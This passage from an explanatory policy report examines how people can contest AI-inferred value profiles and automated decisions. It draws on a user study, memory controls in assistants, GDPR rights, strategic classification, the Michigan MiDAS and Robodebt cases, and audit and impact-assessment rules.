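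Some errors were consistently in one direction. For preciseness, which includes being structured and thoughtful, the average error and the average overestimate were both 1.69 points, which is possible only if the model rated practically everyone as more precise than they rated themselves. Shang and colleagues think this happened partly because people polish their messages at work. One participant said they drafted their messages carefully because they wanted to appear structured, not because they were.

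Participants then saw the two sets of ratings side by side, with the model's reasons and the conversations behind them. The researchers sorted the participants' reactions into five groups.

| Participant's reaction | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model from the start | 141 | 34% |
| Rejected the model's rating | 142 | 35% |
| Chose a compromise | 42 | 10% |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 | 8% |
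| Gave no clear verdict | 55 | 13% |
| Total | 411 | 100% |

The researchers say five to ten reviews in each group could be misclassified. The number of compromises is less certain, because another passage of the paper gives 99 instead of 42 without explaining the difference.

Going by the table, participants clearly disagreed with the model in 215 reviews and kept their own rating in about two thirds of them. The 141 agreements are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they seem. When the model found no examples of a characteristic, it gave a low rating by default. Most people rarely explode with anger at work and rate themselves low on it, so the default often matched their rating even though the model had inferred nothing.

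### Learning or deference

In 31 reviews, participants replaced their own rating with the model's. Shang and colleagues mostly treat this as learning. One participant had said they didn't often make others laugh, then saw examples of themselves doing it. Another recognised a tense meeting and admitted they had underestimated how uneasy they felt. Because people forget things, a quotation from last month can be better evidence than their general impression of themselves.

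But participants saw the quotations together with the model's rating and its argument for that rating, with disagreements of two points or more highlighted in red. They may have changed their minds because of what they had done or because of the model's confident interpretation of it. The latter seems to have happened to the man in *AI and My Values* who began to doubt his answer about national security. Some of the adopted ratings were also flattering, which gave people a reason to believe the model when it rated them as clearer or more structured than they had thought they were.

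The evidence itself could be wrong. One participant concluded that the AI was right about how talkative they were, but noticed that the software had attributed other people's comments to them because they hosted the meetings. The paper doesn't say whether those comments raised the talkativeness rating.

In the study, participants adopted the model's rating in 31 of 215 disagreements (14%). Shang and colleagues argue that these changes make their original agreement figures a lower limit, but that follows only if participants moved closer to the truth. An operator could test this by giving some people a deliberately false rating, supported by real quotations chosen to fit it. If people adopted false ratings about as often, the review would mostly measure how persuasive the software is. An operator could also show people the quotations first and ask for a new self-rating before revealing the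 model's.

The study also doesn't show that correcting a profile improves what an AI does with it. In each of ten workplace situations, participants ranked three replies: one from a model given no information about them, one based on their self-ratings, and one based on ASPECT's profile and examples of their behaviour. They ranked the ASPECT reply first 42.5% of the time, the generic reply 32.5% and the self-rating reply 25%. But the researchers didn't yet know whether the method would work at all, so they used the profiles as they were before participants reviewed them and didn't test replies based on the corrected versions.

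The poor result for self-ratings is weak evidence that people shouldn't write their own profiles. Only the ASPECT reply had examples to imitate, which may explain its advantage, and the difference between it and the generic reply was small. One participant disliked slightly wrong personalisation more than none at all, comparing it to a moulded mask that doesn't fit.

### Turning objections into controls

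Participants' reasons for rejecting a rating show why a single "edit" button isn't enough.

| What went wrong | Example from the study | Control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The software saw only part of what someone did | It missed the small talk before the recording started | Add context |
| It mistook a job for a personality | A manager's discussion of project risks counted as personal worry | Keep a separate profile for work |
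| It misread the tone | A sarcastic remark about dirty green walls counted as sentimentality | Show the quotation and let the person remove it |
| It used a word differently from the person | Constructive criticism counted as being argumentative | Define the label, or let the person change it |
| It confused two speakers | A meeting host got the credit for other people's comments | Delete the false evidence and recalculate |

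Under ASPECT's default rule, someone who deleted the only examples of their thoughtfulness would get a low rating when the software recalculated it. The software should instead record that it has no information about that trait. The honesty tool needs to do the same, or an applicant who successfully disputes a sentence could end up with a worse score.

When someone behaves differently in different settings, a separate profile for each is better than an average. One participant, who talked a lot in meetings but felt uncomfortable doing it, settled on a rating of 4 out of 5, which describes neither their behaviour nor their feelings very well. A work profile could say "talks a lot in meetings" without leading an assistant to assume the person wants long conversations at home.

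A written profile is the easiest kind to edit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could also create their own through an interview and choose what to reveal. They think editing a profile could help people reflect, since they might see which values their choices imply and decide whether they endorse those values. They leave open whether people feel well represented by such profiles and how the software handles contradictions. For example, a user might add "I like blunt feedback" without noticing that an older line says "Sensitive to criticism".

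Someone who doesn't want software to infer anything about them could choose a ready-made profile. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes that communities write and maintain value profiles, which users switch on for particular situations. A user might choose a "Scientific Discourse" profile for a news feed and a "Family-Friendly" one for a group chat. A profile could also contain firm rules, such as that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. Members who disagree with their community's profile could copy it and change the copy. Laws and human rights would limit what any profile can require.

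The advantage is that people would choose a description instead of having to correct one. But Mayer acknowledges that communities could become isolated or radical, that large groups could dominate small ones, and that managing several profiles could be tiring. Switching on a profile written by a church also reveals more about a user's religion than a score for tradition does. The proposal is only a concept so far, with no test on users.

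Finally, people need a way to switch profiling off. The switch should stop the operator from using the existing profile or adding to it, and still leave the person with a decent general service. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

### Controls in assistants and feeds

AI assistants give people some of these controls through memory settings. After OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on both saved memories, which were short notes that users could read and delete one by one, and past conversations. Users had no complete list of what it had picked up from those conversations. They could switch off either kind of memory, or use a temporary chat that didn't draw on or add to memory. Anthropic's memory for Claude, introduced later that year, gave users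 a written summary they could edit and kept a separate memory for each project.

Users can correct a profile more easily when the assistant keeps a readable list of notes than when it searches old chats. A user can delete a saved note that says "User is vegetarian", but there is no such note to delete if the assistant infers this afresh from 30 old conversations about recipes. Even with saved notes, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete the memory that came from it, so a user who wanted both gone had to delete both.

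Companies change these settings often, and a settings page doesn't show whether a control works. An operator can test a control by changing one line in a profile, such as "prefers formal language", and comparing the assistant's answers before and after. The operator should also repeat some questions without changing anything, because a language model's answers vary even when the profile stays the same.

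Outsiders have run this kind of test on video recommendations. For *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited more than 22,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button to YouTube for rejecting a video. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

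| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. This is fair when a user dislikes one video and not its whole topic, but it also means that users can't tell much from the button's label about what pressing it will do. The percentages may not hold for YouTube users today, because the participants were volunteers and YouTube has had years to change its system.

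Switching off personalised ranking altogether has a larger effect. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably. An off switch can therefore work as described and still produce a feed that some users like less, which is a reason to offer finer controls as well.

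### Making a correction reach every copy

Suppose the honesty tool scored one applicant's answers under another applicant's name, and the employer corrects the score. The old score may remain in several other places.

| Where the old score survives | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Recruiters' spreadsheets and interview notes | Find and correct them |
| The vendor and a sister company | Tell them about the correction |
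| Labels that someone derived from the score, such as "unsuitable for handling cash" | Recalculate or delete them |
| The mixed-up answers | Move them to the right file, so that the next run doesn't repeat the error |
| The rejection | Have someone decide the case again |

Article 19 of the GDPR requires the employer to tell everyone who received the data about a correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the applicant asks, the employer must also identify those recipients. Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that organisations could answer a request for access by naming only categories of recipients, such as "business partners", which would leave people unable to trace their data. But in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people can generally find out exactly who received their data. People may still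 have to follow up with a recipient that ignores the correction.

Inferences drawn from an entry are harder to trace than copies of it. If a language model reads "low honesty" and adds "may exaggerate qualifications" to its notes, deleting the first entry doesn't remove the second. Inferred entries can multiply quickly, as they did in Sun and colleagues' trial. The operator therefore has to record which entries each inference came from when the model makes it, because this may be impossible to reconstruct later.

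If a user deletes the inference "values tradition" but the software rereads the same messages every night, the inference may reappear by morning. To prevent this, the operator has to record that the user rejected it. This record retains a little information about something the user wanted gone, so the operator should use it only for this purpose.

Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of their data can generally require an organisation to store the data without using it while the organisation checks it. An applicant who disputes a score before the decision can therefore stop the employer from rejecting them because of that score until the check is finished.

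Correcting a profile doesn't by itself reverse a rejection already sent. But if the employer records which decisions used each score, it can find the ones that a correction affects. One complaint may also reveal many errors. If the software swapped two applicants' answers, the other applicant's score is wrong too, and a fault in the upload may have affected hundreds more. The employer should look for these errors without waiting for each person to complain.

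### Will people game their profiles?

An employer might reasonably object that if applicants could edit their honesty scores, all 100,000 would enter 100. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this kind of problem as a game. An organisation chooses a classifier, and people then change what it sees if the benefit is worth the cost. Someone with original data *x* picks the version *x′* that maximises

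benefit of the result for *x′* − cost of changing *x* to *x′*

Typing a new score takes no effort and might win a job, so everyone does it and the score becomes useless. Proving that the manager was in hospital is easy if it is true and difficult if it isn't, so the employer can still learn from that kind of correction.

However, forbidding edits doesn't stop applicants from gaming the honesty tool, because they can ask a chatbot to write their answers. Suppose half of the 1,800 people the tool would flag correctly avoid a flag this way, as do a quarter of the 4,900 it would flag wrongly. The tool then makes 900 correct flags and 3,675 wrong ones, and the share that are correct falls from 27% to 20%. Keeping the profile secret wouldn't help much either, since most applicants can guess that a question about a mistake at work is partly about honesty.

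The employer might respond by raising the threshold, but this could hurt people who don't tailor their answers to the classifier. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that a stricter threshold makes qualified people do more to prove themselves, and that the burden can fall hardest on groups for whom changing their data is more difficult. In the hiring example, moving the threshold from 20 to 30 would wrongly flag another 6,860 people at the original error rates, including honest applicants who wrote their own answers.

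Gaming is a much weaker objection to letting people edit a chatbot profile. Someone who falsely tells a chatbot that they like formal language gets formal replies, and nobody else is worse off. A change that needs checking elsewhere can therefore be safe in a chatbot profile.

| Change | In a chatbot | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Accept it | Accept it, and check it if there is real doubt |
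| Add context | Accept it | Add it to the file and have a recruiter consider it |
| Change a value score | Accept it | Let the applicant dispute the score, but don't let them choose a new one |
| Delete an inference | Delete it and don't infer it again | Delete it if it is wrong or no longer needed; otherwise a recruiter considers the objection |
| Use a different profile | Let the user choose | Use only information relevant to the job |
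| Switch profiling off | Offer a general version | Let a recruiter assess the application without a score |

The last row of the hiring column goes further than the GDPR requires. If the employer relies on its legitimate interests, applicants can object to the scoring, but the employer may continue if it has compelling grounds that outweigh the applicants' interests. Given how often the tool is wrong, such grounds are hard to imagine. The employer must also make sure that recruiters don't treat an objection as a sign of dishonesty, since someone may object because they write in their second language.

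A few edits to a chatbot's profile of its user need checking because they affect safety or other people. A 12-year-old shouldn't be able to remove protections for children by changing an age estimate to 30. Other edits are safe only while the profile stays with the chatbot the user edited it for. A novelist might tell a chatbot to treat them as an admirer of con artists to get better dialogue for a crime story. If the chatbot company passed that profile to an employer, the novelist could lose a job.

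## Handling a challenge to a decision and repairing the harm

The applicant whose manager was in hospital may want another chance at the job as well as a corrected profile. The employer could delete the score of 14 and still confirm the rejection because of a poor reference, so people also need a way to contest the decision itself and have someone examine it again.

### Who has a right to contest

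Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest a significant, solely automated decision if the organisation relied on a contract or their consent. The organisation normally has a month to respond, but the GDPR does not specify most other details, including whether the decision stays in force during that month.

Draft guidance on the similar British rules from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fills some of these gaps. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation should explain how to challenge a decision when it announces the decision. The reviewer should consider any new evidence as well as the data the software used. Spot checks by the organisation don't count as this review, because the affected person must be able to start it.

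In the hiring example, if the recruiters' review was meaningful, Article 22(3) doesn't cover any of the 3,580 people the employer rejected afterwards, even though 55% of those rejections are wrong. Platform workers are better off, since they can ask for a review even when a person made the decision.

Some employers who think the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply to them are probably mistaken. Chambers (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were likely relying on such decisions without realising it. An employer that offers an appeal to everyone it rejects doesn't have to guess whether the rules apply.

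### A procedure for appeals

For the honesty tool, an appeal could work like this:

1. The employer lets the applicant continue to the next stage, or keeps a place open, until it has decided the appeal.
2. It gives the case to a recruiter who didn't make the first decision and doesn't report to the person who did.
3. The new recruiter sends the applicant the score, the sentences that counted against them and the first recruiter's reason, then hears their reply by phone or in writing.
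4. The recruiter decides within ten working days, because a cashier's job may be gone after a month.
5. The employer gives the applicant reasons that respond to the points they made.
6. If the applicant wins, the employer puts them back in the selection process, corrects the profile, and tells everyone who received the old score.
7. The employer records what caused the mistake and looks for other applicants with the same problem.

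The first step isn't always possible, for instance when a passenger accuses a taxi driver of being drunk. In that case, the platform could decide the driver's appeal within hours and pay the driver for lost work if the accusation was false.

The employer also has to decide who must prove what. Applicants can't prove how much they value honesty, so the employer, which made the claim, should have to support it with evidence other than the score. If the only other evidence is the week's delay, and the applicant has explained the delay, the applicant should win.

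### Disputing a credit report in the United States

American credit bureaus have handled huge numbers of disputes since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must send an adverse-action notice, which names the bureau and explains the person's right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. An employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them. Once someone disputes an entry, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information.

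The notice is a good model for value profiles because it links a refusal to the data behind it. A similar rule for the honesty tool would require the employer to mention the score in any rejection email.

Disputes themselves work much less well. According to the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (2026), a Federal Trade Commission study found that one in five consumers had a verified error in their reports and one in 20 had a serious one. People who can't get an error fixed may complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, which forwards the complaint and publishes how the company responds.

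The share of complaints that end in relief, such as a changed report, has varied widely. Across the three big credit bureaus, it fell from nearly 25% of the complaints covered in 2019 to under 2% in 2021, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022). It then rose under pressure from the CFPB. ProPublica (2026) found that after the Trump administration cut back the CFPB's work in 2025, Experian's relief rate dropped from nearly 20% to less than 1%, and TransUnion's roughly halved. Equifax had just signed a binding agreement with the CFPB to improve its disputes process, and its rate did not fall similarly.

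The bureaus say that credit repair companies file many illegitimate complaints, so a relief rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of valid complaints fail. TransUnion also says it now sends some complaints to an internal channel, whose results outsiders can't see. But it would be odd if Experian's genuine errors had nearly vanished within a year while Equifax's hadn't. Much of the difference is probably because companies investigate more carefully when a regulator is watching.

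Staffing also matters. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries. If the workers had handled every entry themselves and each had worked 2,000 hours that year, they would have had about 32 seconds per entry. TransUnion says it has hired more staff since then but doesn't say how many.

ProPublica describes an accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose credit score fell by about 85 points because the three credit bureaus listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and once through the CFPB, and each bureau replied that it had verified the debt. She then sent TransUnion a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

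Sheppard had a document showing that the entry was wrong, but a person disputing a value score would not, and American courts have made such disputes harder. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) criticises rulings that excuse a bureau if the error isn't "objective and verifiable". Yet the Act requires bureaus to delete disputed information that they can't verify. If the Act covered an honesty score, its wording would support deleting the score, while these rulings would support keeping it. Deletion seems fairer, because otherwise the vaguest claims about a person would be the hardest to remove.

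### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a decision by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS compared people's claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If someone didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same finding even when the person had indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

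MiDAS then issued a demand for the money plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days and the debt remained unpaid, it began seizing tax refunds, and the agency then took part of the person's wages.

Fraud depends on what someone intended, and MiDAS had no means of judging that. It simply treated silence as evidence of dishonesty.

Claimants had to prove their innocence without knowing why the agency suspected them, because its questionnaire did not give the reasons (*Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier opinion in the same litigation). The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, missed hers, and the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but failing to read them is weak evidence that she committed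 fraud.

Appealing on time didn't always stop the collection. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested before the deadline, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before it had considered the information he sent. The agency cancelled the finding in September and returned the money.

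The agency's director switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official warned that a fraud finding "may not be made by an automated system" and needs a complete investigation first, as quoted in a later opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

The state then re-examined old cases in several overlapping groups. The figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the Associated Press (2017) and the public broadcaster WKAR (2017).

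| Cases re-examined | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | About 14,000 | 44% |
| All cases that nobody had appealed, reviewed by August 2017 | More than 62,000 | 70% |

The 93% applies only to the first group, although it is often quoted as the error rate of the whole system. A reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing, since some people had made honest mistakes about their earnings. Nearly half of the findings in the second row were wrong too, despite human involvement, perhaps because staff followed the same decision rules as the software.

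By August 2017, almost four years after the first findings, the state was refunding $20.8 million. Compensation for other harm took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that final approval took another fifteen months.

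Most of those accused got nothing from the settlement. The state acknowledged that MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, but the AI Incident Database reports that the lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names. The settlement covered people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, because claimants had six months to act after a seizure. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people took part. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and Carr reports that many still failed credit checks.

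### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then have no income and claim benefits for the other 13. The student's annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if the student hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though they reported their income correctly.

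A researcher who examined the averaging method for the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that it assumed stable earnings, which many part-time workers and students don't have. Officials had used averaging before, but Robodebt applied it on a much larger scale and shifted the work of finding evidence to recipients. BTW Media reports that they had to enter their old pay details or get records from employers, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they didn't, the system could use the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress.

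People could appeal, and tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government didn't stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in LSJ).

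*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, which meant refunding what people had paid.

The first class action settlement provided A$112 million in compensation but didn't take account of what the inquiry later uncovered. In June 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped, a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, more than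 the debts it had tried to collect.

### Can appeals replace review beforehand?

Some organisations would rather let software decide and correct mistakes on appeal. California's rules already let a business avoid offering an opt-out from automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a human. To test this approach, suppose that 10% of the wrongly rejected applicants in the hiring example appeal and 70% of those win. If *a* is the share who appeal and *w* the share of appeals that succeed, then

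share of wrongful rejections put right = a × w

which here is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. After the recruiters' review, 1,960 people are still wrongly rejected, so appeals help about 137 of them and leave 1,823 rejected.

| Safeguard | False flags put right | People still wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 343 | 4,557 |
| Review before rejection only | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Review, then appeals | 3,077 | 1,823 |

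Appeals alone would help as many people as the review does only if 86% of the wrongly flagged applicants appealed. Even if every appeal succeeded, 60% would need to appeal.

An appeal rate of 10% isn't unreasonably low. Agency figures in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) show that appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, while 62,784 went unappealed, a rate of about 7%. Poor odds don't explain the low rate, because a state audit found that the agency's fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If the other 92% ended in a correction, and that rate held throughout, appeals fixed about 4,560 cases. The later review reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed. Appeals therefore corrected roughly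 one wrong finding in eleven, even though the people affected stood to lose thousands of dollars. A rejected job applicant has less to gain from an appeal and may apply elsewhere instead.

The best argument for relying on appeals is that they take less staff time and give applicants a faster answer. If correctly flagged applicants also appeal 10% of the time, the employer has 670 appeals to hear. At 30 minutes each, they take 335 hours, compared with 1,117 hours for reading every flagged application. Applicants also get an answer at once, while six recruiters would need almost five weeks to finish the review.

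However, the system that takes less work overall also achieves much less. It takes about 59 minutes of work for each wrongful rejection it reverses, compared with 23 minutes for each one the review prevents. The 4,557 people who get a wrong answer benefit little from getting it quickly.

The argument is stronger for a more accurate tool. Suppose the honesty tool flagged the same 1,800 people correctly but only 98 wrongly. Recruiters would spend 316 hours reading 1,898 applications and, at the same success rate, would spare 59 people, or one for every five hours or so of reading. An employer could reasonably want to spend that time on thorough appeals, though Article 22 might still require it to review the rejections first. An honesty score isn't that accurate, though software that checks whether a driver has a licence may be.

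Appeals can also catch mistakes that a review can't. No recruiter could have learned from the application that the manager was in hospital. The employer can get more of this information by making appeals easier, for instance with a link in the rejection email and a short explanation of the score. If 40% appealed instead of 10%, appeals after the review would help 549 people instead of 137.

### Finding the people who didn't appeal

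An operator can help far more people if it treats each successful appeal as a sign of a wider fault. Suppose 50 of the 137 successful appeals show that the tool lowered scores because of spelling mistakes. If these applicants are as likely to appeal and win as other wrongly rejected applicants, each successful appeal represents about 14 wrongly rejected people, so the fault affected about 714 applicants, 664 of whom are still rejected. If second-language writers are less likely to appeal, the true number is higher. The employer can correct the spelling in all the rejected applications and score them again to identify applicants who may need a new decision.

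The ICO's draft guidance encourages organisations to look for patterns in overturned decisions, because frequent changes by reviewers may indicate a faulty system. In Robodebt, the government treated each successful appeal as an isolated case. It lost repeatedly over the same method, income averaging, so it had reason to stop and recheck every debt calculated that way years before it did.

The employer should contact the affected people it finds, without making them apply for a correction, and put them back where they would have been without the error. A refund does this for someone who paid a wrongly claimed debt, but a rejected job applicant usually can't show that they would have been hired. The employer can instead restore their lost chance by interviewing them for the next vacancy. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation,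 including distress, but they have to prove the harm.

A compensation payment can reduce someone's benefits if it counts as income. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the Australian government planned to exempt the new Robodebt payments from tax and income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the bill had passed by 18 September. In Michigan, a judge addressed an earlier stage by ruling that the agency can't collect an alleged overpayment while the person is appealing, as The Michigan Star's *Audit* reports. Under that rule, the agency couldn't have taken Bauserman's tax refund before reading his protest.

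## Auditing the organisation and enforcing the rules

The employer in the hiring example could promise every safeguard described so far and carry out none of them. Applicants wouldn't notice, because each sees only their own rejection. Someone from outside has to compare what the employer promised with what it did, which is possible only if the employer kept records.

### Records that let an outsider check

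Suppose an inspector from the data protection authority visits three months after the employer rejected 3,580 people. The employer claims that a recruiter spent about ten minutes on each flagged application and judged it before seeing the score. The inspector would need the following records to check this and the other safeguards.

| Record | What the inspector can check | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
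| Model version and settings | Whether the same answers still get the same score | That the score was right |
| Text that the tool received | Whether the software mixed up two files or lost an answer | That the applicant wrote the text without help |
| Score | Whether applicants who asked for their score got the real one, and how scores differ between groups | How many flags were false |
| Threshold, with the date of each change | Whether every applicant faced the same cut-off | That 20 was a sensible choice |
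| Reviewer's first judgement, final action and time spent | Whether a person opened the file before the rejection went out | That the reviewer was free to disagree |
| Corrections | Whether a corrected score reached the sister company and reopened the decision | That uncorrected profiles are accurate |
| Appeals and their results | How long appeals took and which arguments succeeded | How many wrongly rejected people never appealed |

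An inspector can more easily use these records to disprove an employer's claims than to prove them. If the log shows that a recruiter confirmed 900 flags in three hours, or one every 12 seconds, they can't have reviewed them properly. An average of ten minutes per flag is weaker evidence of proper review, since a recruiter may have left files open over lunch. The inspector would also want to see the results of the employer's tests of its reviewers.

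The model version is easy to overlook. If another company hosts the tool's language model, that company may update or retire it, and nobody can then rerun the old version to reproduce its answers. The employer therefore has to ask the vendor how long each version will remain available, and store the original outputs either way.

An employer could also alter its log before an inspection. To make such changes detectable, it can send an outside body a daily "hash" of the log, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one sent. The outside body receives only the hash, so it never sees the applicants' data.

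Keeping records long term conflicts with the duty to delete personal data an organisation no longer needs. The employer in the example deletes answers and scores after six months, but regulators can take years to act. The Dutch fine against Uber in 2026, for example, was for events from 2018 to 2022. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full file for anyone who has complained and only totals without names for everyone else, such as how many people each recruiter cleared per week. An inspector who came three years later could still spot the recruiter with 900 decisions in three hours, but couldn't rescore the answers of applicants who hadn't complained.

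### Impact assessments before the tool is used

Logs help after something has gone wrong, while an impact assessment is meant to find problems earlier by making an organisation write down what could happen to people before it starts profiling them.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Systematic and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions always needs one, even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

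In its assessment of the honesty tool, the employer would have to state that about three in four flags are wrong and that checking references is less intrusive. The employer doesn't have to publish the assessment, but an inspector can ask for it. A manager who has signed it can't easily claim later that nobody knew about these problems.

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers matters such as who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and how complaints will work. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that used the honesty tool to hire swimming pool cashiers would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool generally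 wouldn't.

The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to complete the final version before they use a system and update it when the facts change. They will also have to report the results to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, but they don't need its approval.

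### Four levels for each right

The Commission's research department has also issued a method for rating the risks, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), written for scientists who apply for EU research money. It is presented as aligned with the AI Act but "does not constitute official EU guidance", so it isn't the Article 27 questionnaire, and a bank can't assume that following it will be enough.

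The assessor considers each right separately and rates the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the harm would be to undo (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method doesn't use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights.

Averaging the ratings would be a mistake because it can hide a serious risk to one right. An assessor might rate the honesty tool's risk as low for freedom of assembly and the right to education, medium for data protection, and very high for non-discrimination because the tool wrongly flags second-language writers far more often than other applicants. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 2, or "medium". Adding more rights that the tool barely affects would lower the average further,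 even though the second-language writers would be no better off.

The method also responds to a weakness in existing practice. A data protection impact assessment should already cover rights other than data protection, but Mantelero argues that organisations tend to fit every issue into data protection categories and give the other rights limited attention. For example, an employer might write three pages about passwords and storage periods and one sentence about discrimination.

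But the levels are still judgements made by the organisation that wants to use the tool. Honest assessors could disagree about whether a risk is high or medium, and a less honest one could choose whichever level avoids awkward questions. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing an assessment to a checklist is tempting and dangerous. Outsiders can test an assessment only if it makes claims specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "we will stop if any group's false-flag rate exceeds 8%" rather than "we will monitor fairness".

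### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

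impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

American employers usually worry when the impact ratio falls below 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold from discrimination law. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

An unfair tool can also have an acceptable ratio. If "selected" means not flagged, the honesty tool selects 84.5% of second-language writers and 94.3% of everyone else. The ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8, even though honest people in the first group face a much higher risk of a false flag. Because most people in both groups pass, the ratio stays close to 1 even when the groups' flag rates differ widely. The auditor wouldn't have to calculate this ratio, since the law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not language.

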